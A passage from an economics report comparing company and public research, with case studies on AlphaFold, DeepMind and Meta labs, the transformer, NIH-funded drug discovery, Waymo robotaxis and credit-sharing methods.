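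No one can be sure how long accurate prediction of protein structures would have taken without DeepMind. In July 2021, less than eight months after DeepMind's success at CASP, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. But Baker's group had heard DeepMind outline its approach, and knowing that a problem can be solved makes it much easier to solve. The slow progress before 2018 suggests that DeepMind brought the result forward by years rather than months.

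### What came out, and on what terms

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021, along with about 365,000 predicted structures. A year later it released more than 200 million, covering nearly every known protein. The European Bioinformatics Institute, which European governments help fund, hosts the database. In *AlphaFold*, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) report more than 3 million users, including over a million in low- and middle-income countries. They also write that solving these structures by experiment would have taken hundreds of millions of years. That is a poor measure of the benefit, because nobody would have tried to solve most of the structures.

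AlphaFold's value is easier to see in a question it helped to answer. Hill and Stein describe the biologist Andrea Pauli's work on how sperm and egg cells fuse. Her laboratory had found a protein on zebrafish eggs that was essential for fertilisation, but didn't know how the protein recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for a little-studied sperm protein led her team to suspect that three sperm proteins worked together, and experiments confirmed it.

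Later systems came with more restrictions.

| System | What outsiders get | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | The code, the trained model and the predictions, but not the code for training it | Allowed; for the trained model, since 2022 |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | A web service; after six months, the code, with the trained model for academics on request | Not allowed |
| Isomorphic's drug design engine (2026) | A report on its performance | Only Isomorphic and its partners |

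AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Alphabet set up in 2021. When Nature published the paper without the code, more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind released the code in November 2024. Isomorphic Labs reports that its newer engine is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how drug-like molecules bind, but it has not released the engine.

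DeepMind and Isomorphic shared less as the work got closer to drugs they could sell, as we would expect from Arora and colleagues' findings on rivals. The restrictions on AlphaFold 3 may have done less harm than Celera's contracts did, because academics quickly built substitutes, although this meant society paid for the same work twice. A group at MIT released a free program of similar accuracy in November 2024.

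Free access to AlphaFold probably mattered most to people who could not have paid for it. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) found in *AI-qualizing Science* that AlphaFold helped researchers at lower-ranked universities publish a larger share of the papers in top journals. Arrow's argument for a price of zero fits this case well.

### Two evaluations that seem to disagree

The two main evaluations of AlphaFold 2 give very different impressions. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), an Innovation Growth Lab study, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures. Hill and Stein found that the total number of experimental structures in the field hardly changed.

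Google DeepMind funded the first study, although Ampudia and Richardson state that their lab kept full control of the methods, analysis and report. They used citations to identify researchers who had built on AlphaFold 2 and compared them with other structural biologists who had similar earlier records. They also compared AlphaFold with other recent advances in the field. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the tool's effect from existing differences between researchers who adopt it and those who don't.

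Their results for applied work were mixed. Papers that built on AlphaFold 2 were no more likely to be about disease than other structural biology papers. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite them, but researchers who used AlphaFold saw no clear increase in clinical citations to their work as a whole. Patents cited the work more often, as they did for other recent advances. Hassabis and colleagues mention the doubled clinical citations and the patents, but not the lack of a clear increase for researchers. In a later essay, *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, Richardson (2026) called the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

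Hill and Stein instead counted every structure in the Protein Data Bank from 2017 to early 2024, excluding duplicates and Covid-19 proteins. The count stayed level or rose very slightly after AlphaFold's release in July 2021, whereas it should have fallen if AlphaFold had replaced experiments. Most of the structures near the end of the period came from data that experimenters collected after the release, so they weren't just finishing old projects.

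Researchers did change how they work out protein structures. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the shape. This is much easier if they start from a similar shape, which before AlphaFold had to come from a similar protein that someone had already solved. By early 2024, AlphaFold predictions were the starting point for more than half of the structures with no close relative in the archive, counting only those where researchers used this shortcut and named their starting point.

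Experiments are still useful because the predictions have limits. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's usual shape, but a drug designer may need to know its shape when a drug is attached. Some researchers may also keep doing experiments simply because that is what they know how to do.

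Both findings can be true because AlphaFold's users are a minority. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers that cited AlphaFold 2. Suppose that AlphaFold really did make these users 47% more productive. Of every 100 structures, they produced 20.5, but without AlphaFold they would have produced

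20.5 / 1.47 = 13.9

The total would then have been 93.4 instead of 100, so AlphaFold raised the field's output by about 7%. A change that small is easy to miss in quarterly counts that go up and down. The true effect could be even smaller, because the most productive laboratories may have been the quickest to adopt AlphaFold, and users may have taken time on shared X-ray machines that others would have used.

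AlphaFold seems to have had a clearer effect on which proteins people study. Sun and colleagues found that the share of new structures from unfamiliar proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The fall stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change came mainly from papers that cited AlphaFold and from proteins for which it gave high-confidence predictions. If unfamiliar proteins take longer to solve, a laboratory could benefit a lot from AlphaFold without producing more structures.

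Hill and Stein found the same shift in research that uses structures. Only about 8% of the proteins in their sample had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Compared with those, the other proteins attracted 16% to 25% more papers after the release, and 35% to 40% more by 2024. Because this is a relative measure, some of the increase may be attention that moved from familiar proteins to neglected ones. That could still be valuable if scientists had concentrated on the familiar ones mostly out of habit.

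Hill and Stein found no sign that AlphaFold had similarly shifted early drug research toward the newly predicted proteins. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein, but the estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many such tests secret. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the paper, suggests that biologists must first show that a protein matters in a disease, which a predicted shape can't do. Many candidates remain, since approved drugs act on only about 15% of the 4,500 or so proteins that drugs might target.

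### What has reached patients

By late 2026, Isomorphic had not brought a medicine to patients or announced a human trial of one. Its statement on its latest funding round, Isomorphic Labs (2026), describes "positive preclinical results", from before any tests in people, for its own cancer and immunology programmes and for work with partners. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) points out that the company gave no data and didn't name its first candidate or say when human tests would begin. In January 2025 Hassabis, who also runs Isomorphic, said he hoped to have drugs in trials by the end of that year.

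This isn't yet a sign of failure, because drugs usually take 10 to 15 years to develop and Isomorphic is five years old. But it means that any benefit patients have had from AlphaFold so far has come through other researchers' work.

Investors are willing to wait. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reports that Isomorphic's two funding rounds in 2026 were the largest in biotechnology that year. Together with an earlier round, they total $7.7 billion, more than half of what it would cost to produce the world's public protein structures at $100,000 each. Eli Lilly and Novartis have also paid a total of $82.5 million upfront for joint research.

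The $5 billion invested in the drug company Isomorphic supports the argument that companies will pay for expensive development when they can own the result. Few grant agencies could put that much into one company. But not all of the money is private in the usual sense, because the investors include Britain's Sovereign AI Fund and Temasek, which the government of Singapore owns.

### The end of the AlphaFold team

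In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Most of the original authors had moved to other work over the previous year, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. Some joined projects built around Gemini, while others went to enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, or to Isomorphic. Nearly a quarter of the authors who had worked full time at DeepMind had left the company. Jumper moved to a team trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding, then left for Anthropic.

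Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, told the newspaper that the laboratory had changed its strategy. For nine years it had organised each project around one great scientific challenge with a clear goal. It now concentrates on Gemini-based systems that help scientists with many kinds of research and may eventually automate parts of it.

Critics worried that the company was losing interest in science that doesn't make money. *诺奖级 AlphaFold 团队被拆散，DeepMind 科研战略迎重大调整* (钟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that several computational biologists shared this worry, and adds that universities lack the computing power and engineers to take over. *哈萨比斯过河拆桥？* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese commentary, says the decision is part of a wider trend in which ByteDance and other technology companies are also reconsidering their science teams as AI competition gets more expensive.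 *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, which is often critical of the industry, argues more generally that leading AI companies put their finances first when these conflict with their public missions.

Other scientists weren't alarmed. Moult told Randolph that the decision was "not surprising", because DeepMind had solved the particular problem it set out to solve. The database and the prediction service remain available, and researchers elsewhere have reproduced and extended much of the work. DeepMind also told Randolph that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier.

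Both views fit the facts. If a team has reached its goal, moving its members to new problems makes sense because researchers are scarce. Companies may be better at this than universities, where a laboratory can continue after its original question has been answered. But Moult also said that several related problems "certainly aren't fully solved yet", such as how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them. Binding matters to drug companies, so Isomorphic has a reason to study it. Work with no commercial use and no clear test of success probably falls to universities.

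### Meta's laboratory and the limits on publishing

Meta's AI laboratory, FAIR, has changed in a similar way. Meta, then called Facebook, founded it in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who kept his professorship at New York University. FAIR was at least as open as DeepMind. It released PyTorch, which became the most widely used software for building neural networks, and in 2022 Meta handed control of it to a nonprofit foundation. PyTorch probably helped Meta too, since outsiders improved a tool its own engineers used, but most of the benefit surely went to others.

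FAIR also had a protein team, which in 2022 released more than 600 million predicted structures, many of them from microbes that nobody had grown in a laboratory. Its program was less accurate than AlphaFold but much faster. Meta closed the team the following year while cutting costs, and some of the researchers founded a start-up to continue the work. In 2025 the start-up's team joined Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund through their philanthropy. This suggests that good research can continue after a company drops it if the people and the code can leave.

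The rest of FAIR became a lower priority as Meta put more money into language models. In October 2025 the company cut about 600 jobs across its AI division, including some at FAIR, and in November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company.

DeepMind became more careful about what its researchers published. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back generative AI papers it considered strategically important for six months, and that researchers needed approval from more people to publish. Some current and former employees said it had become harder to publish work that might help competitors or make Gemini look bad.

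A six-month delay does limited harm by itself. Celera's restrictions lasted up to two years, and DeepMind's rule still allows publication afterward. Papers that never appear are a bigger loss, and nobody outside the company can count them. Google risked little by sharing AI research while few rivals could turn it into a product that threatened search. After ChatGPT, sharing became much riskier. The openness that supporters of these laboratories admire therefore depended partly on weak competition, as it did at Bell Labs.

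### When companies prove theorems

AI companies still do basic research, despite their retreat from protein research. Their systems now prove major mathematical results, and a theorem with no application in view is about as basic as research gets. In early November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider reported that the start-up's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 claim about prime numbers, was also proved that month with the help of AI.

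The work of AI company labs makes it hard to maintain the simple claim that companies neglect basic research. Nelson and Arrow expected companies to avoid such work because nobody can charge for a theorem, but an AI company can benefit from one without charging for it. A hard proof shows customers and recruits what the company's models can do, and the same reasoning ability helps with software that people will pay for. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a Gemini-based system that writes and tests programs, found a better way to multiply certain small tables of numbers. It also found a way to schedule work in Google's data centres that, by the company's figures, saves 0.7% of their computing capacity.

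The economists' argument still applies to the choice of problems. A famous conjecture attracts a company much as CASP did, because everyone can tell whether the company has succeeded. A program called Lean checked the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two academics who posed it, wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. A company gets much less out of 20 years of measurements in a forest, or a new theory that other scientists may take a decade to accept. It may also lose interest in famous problems once solving them no longer impresses anyone.

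These results also depended on earlier public work. Academics posed the questions and developed most of the mathematics that the models learned from. Lean came from Microsoft's research laboratory, but volunteers, many of them university mathematicians, wrote most of its library of checked mathematics. So universities supplied the questions and the background knowledge, and companies supplied the tool that found the answers. This differs somewhat from Bush's division of labour, in which universities make the discoveries and companies apply them.

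### When a company keeps a discovery secret

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first. Their joint statement named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

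Arrow's case for sharing information freely assumes that one person's use of it doesn't hurt anyone else. That holds for a protein structure that helps a biologist, but not for a method of breaking codes. Publishing the method now would help attackers at once, while banks and hospitals could take years to replace their software. DeepMind and its partner made a small exception of the same kind when they left viral proteins out of AlphaFold's database for safety reasons.

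Public research can be just as secret. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the RSA method of encryption, which the agency kept secret until 1997. Three researchers at MIT found the same method independently in 1977 and published it, and it later protected online payments around the world. If they hadn't published it, the agency's secrecy would have deprived society of a great benefit. The companies in 2026 are in a different position, because they are withholding ways to attack messages rather than protect them.

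Withholding the details also has drawbacks. People who run other systems can't tell whether those systems are at risk or what to repair first, and outside mathematicians can't check how serious the weaknesses are. Secrecy also leaves two companies and a few governments with knowledge that they could misuse or that could be stolen from them. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest while vulnerable systems are being replaced, and it weakens as the replacements spread. Messages that attackers recorded earlier will remain at risk even after the systems are replaced, so some details may need to stay secret for longer.

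## How results reach users: skills, know-how and product teams

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to withhold their methods. But a result can be hard to use even after its discoverers have published everything they can put into words, because part of what they know is skill. How that skill spreads affects whether company or university research does more for the public.

### What a paper leaves out

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. He worked out the rule that cyclists follow to stay upright, which relates the sharpness of each turn to the bicycle's tilt and the square of its speed, but nobody learns to ride by studying it.

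The sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge by following British physicists who were trying to build a new kind of gas laser (Collins 1974, *The TEA Set*). A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked at one.

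Even the successful builders didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a heavy capacitor that had to sit close to the laser's top electrode. Physicists who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold it there. Those who had only a circuit diagram put it on the bench, and the longer wire stopped the laser from working. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

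The physicists also withheld know-how. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article never contains enough for someone else to do the same thing. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins thought cooperation over the electrodes could have saved one group about six months and £2,000. All seven British laboratories belonged to universities or the government, so companies aren't the only ones that withhold know-how.

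This was a small study of one device. The problem can last much longer than it did for the laser. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a Russian measurement of sapphire crystals that Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat. He attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

### Companies near star scientists

If know-how travels with people, companies that need it should start up near the people who have it. Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer tested this in biotechnology, which grew out of a 1973 method for splicing DNA. They identified 327 "star" scientists. Each had recorded more than 40 genetic-sequence discoveries by 1990 or written at least 20 articles reporting them, according to NBER's summary of the project, *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology*.

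In 1998 Zucker, Darby and Brewer reported that the number of active star scientists in an area helped predict when and where American biotechnology companies started, even after allowing for the quality of local universities. In related work on California, Zucker and Darby found that companies did better if their own scientists wrote papers with the stars. For an average company, five such papers were associated with about five more products in development. According to *Virtuous Circles of Productivity*, this was because stars were protective of their ideas in the early years, so companies could learn the techniques only by working beside them in the laboratory.

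The stars' know-how may not explain all of this. The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) points out that the studies did not compare the effect of these ties with that of licensing university inventions. A star who works with a company may also have invented something the company licenses, and the licence could account for some of the company's success. Promising companies may also find it easier to attract stars.

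The same caution applies to simpler comparisons of places. Jaffe, Shupp and Tartari (2025), in *Real Effects of Academic Research Revisited*, compare American cities that have a major research university with cities that don't. The university cities had about 4.5 times as many patents per person in 1970, and more than seven times as many by 2015. But they note that Silicon Valley's pleasant weather could have attracted good scientists and companies independently of each other.

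### What companies learn from use

One of the better arguments for company research is based on tacit knowledge. A company that researches, builds, sells and repairs the same product employs people who know things no paper contains. If a part keeps failing in cold weather, the repair staff can show it to the engineer who designed it. Mansfield made a similar point in *Contributions of New Technology to the Economy*. He wrote that product development needs knowledge of markets and production that comes only from first-hand experience, so he didn't expect universities to play a central part in it.

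Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, turned this into a general model in 1986. They were arguing against what they called the linear model, in which research leads to development, then to production and finally to marketing. Bush's division of labour is often read this way. They objected that the linear model has no route back from users to designers or scientists. Their own "chain-linked" model starts with a design and has five paths:

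- The main chain runs from a design through testing and production to sale.
- Complaints and requests from users lead to changes at every earlier stage.
- When designers get stuck, they first use existing science, and they turn to new research only if that fails.
- Occasionally new science starts a product, as it did with semiconductors and lasers.
- Products such as instruments help scientists do further research.

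One of their examples is a car engine that burns less fuel. The designer needs petrol and air to mix almost perfectly, and no existing device does this. She asks colleagues, searches the literature and consults experts on turbulence. If none of them has an answer, she has found a research question that a physicist might never have thought worth asking.

Kline and Rosenberg also cite John Enos's study of four new processes in oil refining. Introducing a process cut costs by an average of 1.5% a year, while later improvements cut them by 4.5%. An American power station needed seven pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than one in the 1960s, with no single famous invention in between. A history of scientific breakthroughs would leave out most of that gain, and much of the credit belongs to companies.

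This doesn't mean the company making the product also has to do the research. Another of their examples, Ludwig Prandtl, was a university professor whose work on the flow of air over wings led to a new branch of mathematics. Know-how can also travel from a company to a university. In the 1950s Stanford sent a young engineer, James Gibbons, to work part time at William Shockley's new semiconductor company. According to a history quoted by the National Research Council, his task was to learn how to make silicon devices and bring the techniques back.

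### Who carries the know-how

Universities can pass on skills without making products, because they train the people companies hire. According to Jaffe and colleagues, American universities spend about $200 billion a year on teaching, twice what they and related nonprofits spend on research. Each graduate can take what she learned to several employers. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that new PhDs increased company research, while published papers alone had little effect.

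Companies that work with universities seem to care more about recruiting graduates than about supporting basic research. In a survey by NACRO, a network of university staff who work with companies, 85% of the companies that responded called recruiting graduates a "very important" goal of working with universities, while 34% said this about supporting basic research relevant to their products. Because the survey covers only companies that already deal with universities, it may overstate how much companies in general value universities.

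A company's own know-how, however, may never leave the company. NCSES's *Importance of types of intellectual property protections* reports that in 2022 about 45% of American companies with R&D considered trade secrets very important, compared with 28% for patents. A patent has to describe the invention, but a trade secret can stay hidden indefinitely. The company's customers still benefit from a better product, but its rivals' customers have to wait until the rivals work out the same thing or hire someone who knows it.

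### The transformer

The transformer, the neural-network design behind most modern language models, is a good test of both arguments. Eight researchers, nearly all at Google, published it in 2017 in the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier translation programs processed a sentence one word at a time, which made them slow to train. A transformer processes the words together and calculates how much each one should influence the interpretation of the others.

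The design's origin fits Kline and Rosenberg's model. Google ran a widely used translation service, so it had a practical reason to want faster training, and it had the chips to try new designs. But the central technique, attention, came from academic work on translation by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced it at the University of Montreal in 2014.

The transformer's later history gives less support to the idea that one company should do everything. Google put a transformer-based model into its search engine in 2019. But OpenAI, which had no search engine or translation service, built its GPT models on the published design and released ChatGPT in 2022, before Google had a public chatbot. Google had more users to learn from but, consistent with Arrow's argument about monopolists, also more to lose from a product that might replace ordinary search.

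Copying a transformer was also much easier than copying the laser. Google released its code, and in 2018 Alexander Rush at Harvard published a working version with line-by-line explanations. Software is easier to pass on than a description of hardware because the recipient can run the code directly. Training a very large model still takes practical skill. When Meta trained one with 175 billion parameters, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months. Meta published the team's logbook, which records the kind of detail papers usually omit.

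Google's know-how also spread when employees left. All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 paper had left by 2023, and most of them started companies. California courts don't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, which made leaving easier. Google later paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back one of the eight, Noam Shazeer. If Google had kept the paper's design secret, other companies might have had to wait for those departures or discover it themselves. OpenAI benefited greatly from Google's openness, but it did not disclose GPT-4's size or training method when it released the model in 2023.

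### What companies say they use

Economists have surveyed companies to find out how often they depend on academic research. In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Mansfield (1991) surveyed research executives at 76 large American companies in seven industries. He asked what share of their companies' new products and processes from 1975 to 1985 would have been delayed by at least a year, or never developed, without academic research from the previous 15 years.

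| | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Not possible without recent academic research, or much delayed | 11% | 9% |
| Developed with very substantial help from it | 8% | 6% |
| Drug companies only: not possible, or much delayed | 27% | 29% |
| Oil companies only: not possible, or much delayed | 1% | 1% |

On average, the products appeared about seven years after the academic finding. The executives thought that, without academic research, the products and processes in the first row would have been delayed by an average of at least nine years. Mansfield used the executives' estimates of sales and savings to calculate a social return on academic research of 28% a year, which he called rough and tentative. A follow-up covering 1986 to 1994 gave similar results, according to AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*.

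About four fifths of new products therefore did not depend heavily on recent academic work. But the 15-year limit excludes older science, and almost every electrical product uses physics that academics worked out long ago. Executives may also forget where an idea came from, or prefer to credit their own staff. Large companies may also not be typical. Mansfield cites an earlier study in which firms with fewer than 100 employees introduced almost 60% of the innovations based on university inventions, compared with about 20% of other innovations.

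Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2002), in *Links and Impacts*, used a 1994 survey of American manufacturers to find out how public research reaches them. They defined public research as work done in universities and government laboratories, whoever paid for it. INFORMS's *Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector, Says Management Science Study* (2002), a summary from the journal's publisher, reports that 90% of respondents named customers as a source of new projects and 74% named their own manufacturing operations. Public research was rarely the most important source. It helped companies finish existing projects about as often as it suggested new ones. This is close to Kline and Rosenberg's account, in which people turn to science when they get stuck.

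In 26 of the 34 industries, at least half of the respondents still considered some field of public research at least moderately important. They learned about it mainly through publications, conferences, informal conversations and consulting. Patents and licences mattered much less, except in pharmaceuticals. A company can use papers constantly without doing more research when more papers are published, so these answers don't necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues' finding that papers had little effect on established companies. To use papers, a company also needs people who can understand them.

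### Where new drugs come from

Drugs are better documented than most products, so researchers can trace the work behind them without relying on executives' memories. Cleary, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, searched for papers on 356 drugs that American regulators approved from 2010 to 2019, and on the molecules in the body that those drugs act on. They found research relevant to 354 of the drugs that was funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The funding came to $187 billion, 83% of it for basic research on the target molecules rather than work on the drugs themselves.

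A later study gave a much lower share. Pierre Azoulay and three colleagues examined the patents on 557 small-molecule drugs approved from 2000 to 2023. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports that 59.4% had a patent citing at least one NIH-supported paper, but only 7.1% had a direct link to an NIH-backed project. The results differ because the definitions of a link do:

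| What counts as a link | Share of drugs |
|---|---|
| An NIH-funded paper on the drug or its target | 99.4% |
| A patent that cites an NIH-supported paper | 59.4% |
| Not possible, or much delayed, without recent academic research (Mansfield's executives) | 27% |
| A direct link between the patent and an NIH-backed project | 7.1% |

The first definition is very broad. Cleary and colleagues' search for target molecules returned 1.9 million papers, many of which the drugs' inventors can't have read. The last is too narrow because it misses discoveries that an inventor learned as a student and never thought to cite. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that a citation doesn't prove the drug depended on the cited work.

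Companies paid for most of the trials. Zhou, Jackson and Ledley (2023) found in *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* that NIH spending on trials of recently approved drugs was about 10% of what companies spent, and less than 5% for the large final trials. For-profit companies also sponsored more than 99% of the drugs.

Including basic research changes the comparison between public and company spending. Cleary and colleagues put NIH spending at $1.44 billion for each drug that was the first to act on its target. The figure falls to $599 million per drug if spending on basic research is spread over all the drugs that use the same target. Estimates of company spending range from about $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion per drug, including failures and, in the higher figure, the cost of tying up money for years. After making the accounting more comparable, Cleary and colleagues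 concluded that the NIH had spent no less than companies. But much of the NIH research would have been worth doing anyway because it taught biologists about disease, so charging all of it to the drugs overstates what they cost the public.

### From a desert race to robotaxis

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs taxis without drivers, and its history covers the whole chain from public research to daily use.

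| Period | What happened | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| From the 1980s | Carnegie Mellon University built experimental self-driving vehicles | Largely the US military |
| 2004–2007 | Teams raced driverless vehicles through the desert and then a mock town | DARPA, the military's research agency, offered the prizes; universities and sponsors paid many of the costs |
| 2009–2016 | Google hired leading contestants and developed the technology | Google |
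| Since 2016 | Waymo turned it into a taxi service | Alphabet and, since 2020, outside investors |

In the first race, in 2004, the best vehicle covered just over seven miles of a course about 140 miles long. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford University's team won $2 million. Carnegie Mellon won the 2007 contest in the mock town. Google's project began in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon soon joined. People whom universities and public money had helped to train brought their know-how to Google.

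The contests cost the public little because most losing teams paid their own costs, much like the aircraft makers Hitch described. But turning a car that could finish a race into a taxi took much more work. Google spent about $1.1 billion on the project from 2009 to 2015, according to court documents, and Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported. No university could have paid for that work, and few public agencies would have kept going for so long without a product.

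Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) relays the company's estimate that the cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The company puts the reduction at 82%, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of roughly 1,026. The reduction was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, who don't pay Waymo, so their added safety is a spillover that a count of patents or papers would miss.

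An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found a smaller but still large advantage. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68% (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The gap was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. It is also too early to measure deaths precisely. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

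Waymo's setbacks show that a company discovers some problems only by putting a product into use. Earlier in 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). On November 11 California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars entered another closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, both for entering closed lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

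Engineers could hardly have listed every such situation in a laboratory, which supports Kline and Rosenberg. But the repeated recall shows that finding a problem in use doesn't guarantee a quick solution. Unless Waymo shares what it learns about roadworks and hand signals, every other maker of driverless cars will have to learn it themselves on public roads.

### Dividing the credit

If Waymo needed both DARPA and Google to exist, each can claim all the credit for it, as public and company researchers can for the GLP-1 drugs. Mansfield wrote that academic findings are often "necessary but not sufficient" for a new drug.

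The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide credit so that the shares add up to the total. Each contributor is credited with the value it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join. Suppose a drug worth 100 needs one university and one company. Whichever joins second adds the full 100, and each is second in half of the orders, so each gets 50.

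If a second company could have developed the drug just as well, there are six possible orders. The university adds 100 in the four where it isn't first, so it gets about 67. Each company adds 100 only in the one order where it arrives after the university and before its rival, so each gets about 17. If instead two universities could have made the discovery and only one company could have developed it, the company would get about 67. A contributor's share therefore depends on how easily someone else could have taken its place, which a list of participants doesn't show.

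The method is flawed because the shares depend on how the chain is divided. If the drug needs one university and one company, each gets 50. But if an accountant counts the company's laboratory and factory separately, there are three necessary links with 33 each, and the company's total rises to 67 although nothing about the drug has changed.

Removing one contributor usually delays a product rather than preventing it. Suppose a drug brings benefits of 10 units a year. If the discovery behind it would have come nine years later without the university, the university's work was worth about 90 units. If a rival would have developed the drug two years after the company did, the company's work was worth about 20. These figures don't have to add up to the drug's total value, because each measures only what one contributor changed. They are also hard to check, since nobody can observe when the drug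 would have arrived otherwise.

People want to divide credit between public and company research for at least two reasons, which call for different evidence. One is to judge whether the public gets a fair return, for example through lower drug prices. Cleary and colleagues hope that comparing public and company investment will help governments do this. Past spending is relevant to that question, which is partly about fairness. The other reason is to set next year's budget, and for that a government needs to know what would change if it spent more or less. NIH research has some link to nearly every new drug, but the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a 10% cut to NIH funding would eventually mean about 4.5% fewer new drugs, or roughly two fewer a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cuts to NIH, FDA could slash drug approvals* (2025). The full effect would take 30 years to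 appear.

The best use of additional funding depends on which stage of the process is delaying the others. If promising drugs are already waiting for someone to pay for trials, another discovery about a target molecule may have to wait too. More money for trials will mostly go to testing weaker drugs if companies are short of good targets.

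## Projects that fail, are shelved or never start

GLP-1 drugs and robotaxis reached the public, but most research projects never produce anything people can use. Failures matter to this comparison because they cost money and other researchers may learn from them. They are also harder to study than successes, because companies rarely write about drugs that didn't work and journals rarely publish experiments that found no effect.

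### Counting the failures

Survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a group only by its successful members, can make the worse of two laboratories look better. Suppose Laboratory A has had two famous successes and 18 failures, and Laboratory B has had two famous successes and eight failures. Each success cost $100 million. A's successes were worth $900 million each to society and B's were worth $600 million each, so A looks better when only the successes are counted.

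| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit per dollar, successes only | $9.00 | $6.00 |
| Cost of failures | 18 × $50 million | 8 × $25 million |
| Total cost | $1.1 billion | $400 million |
| Total benefit | $1.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
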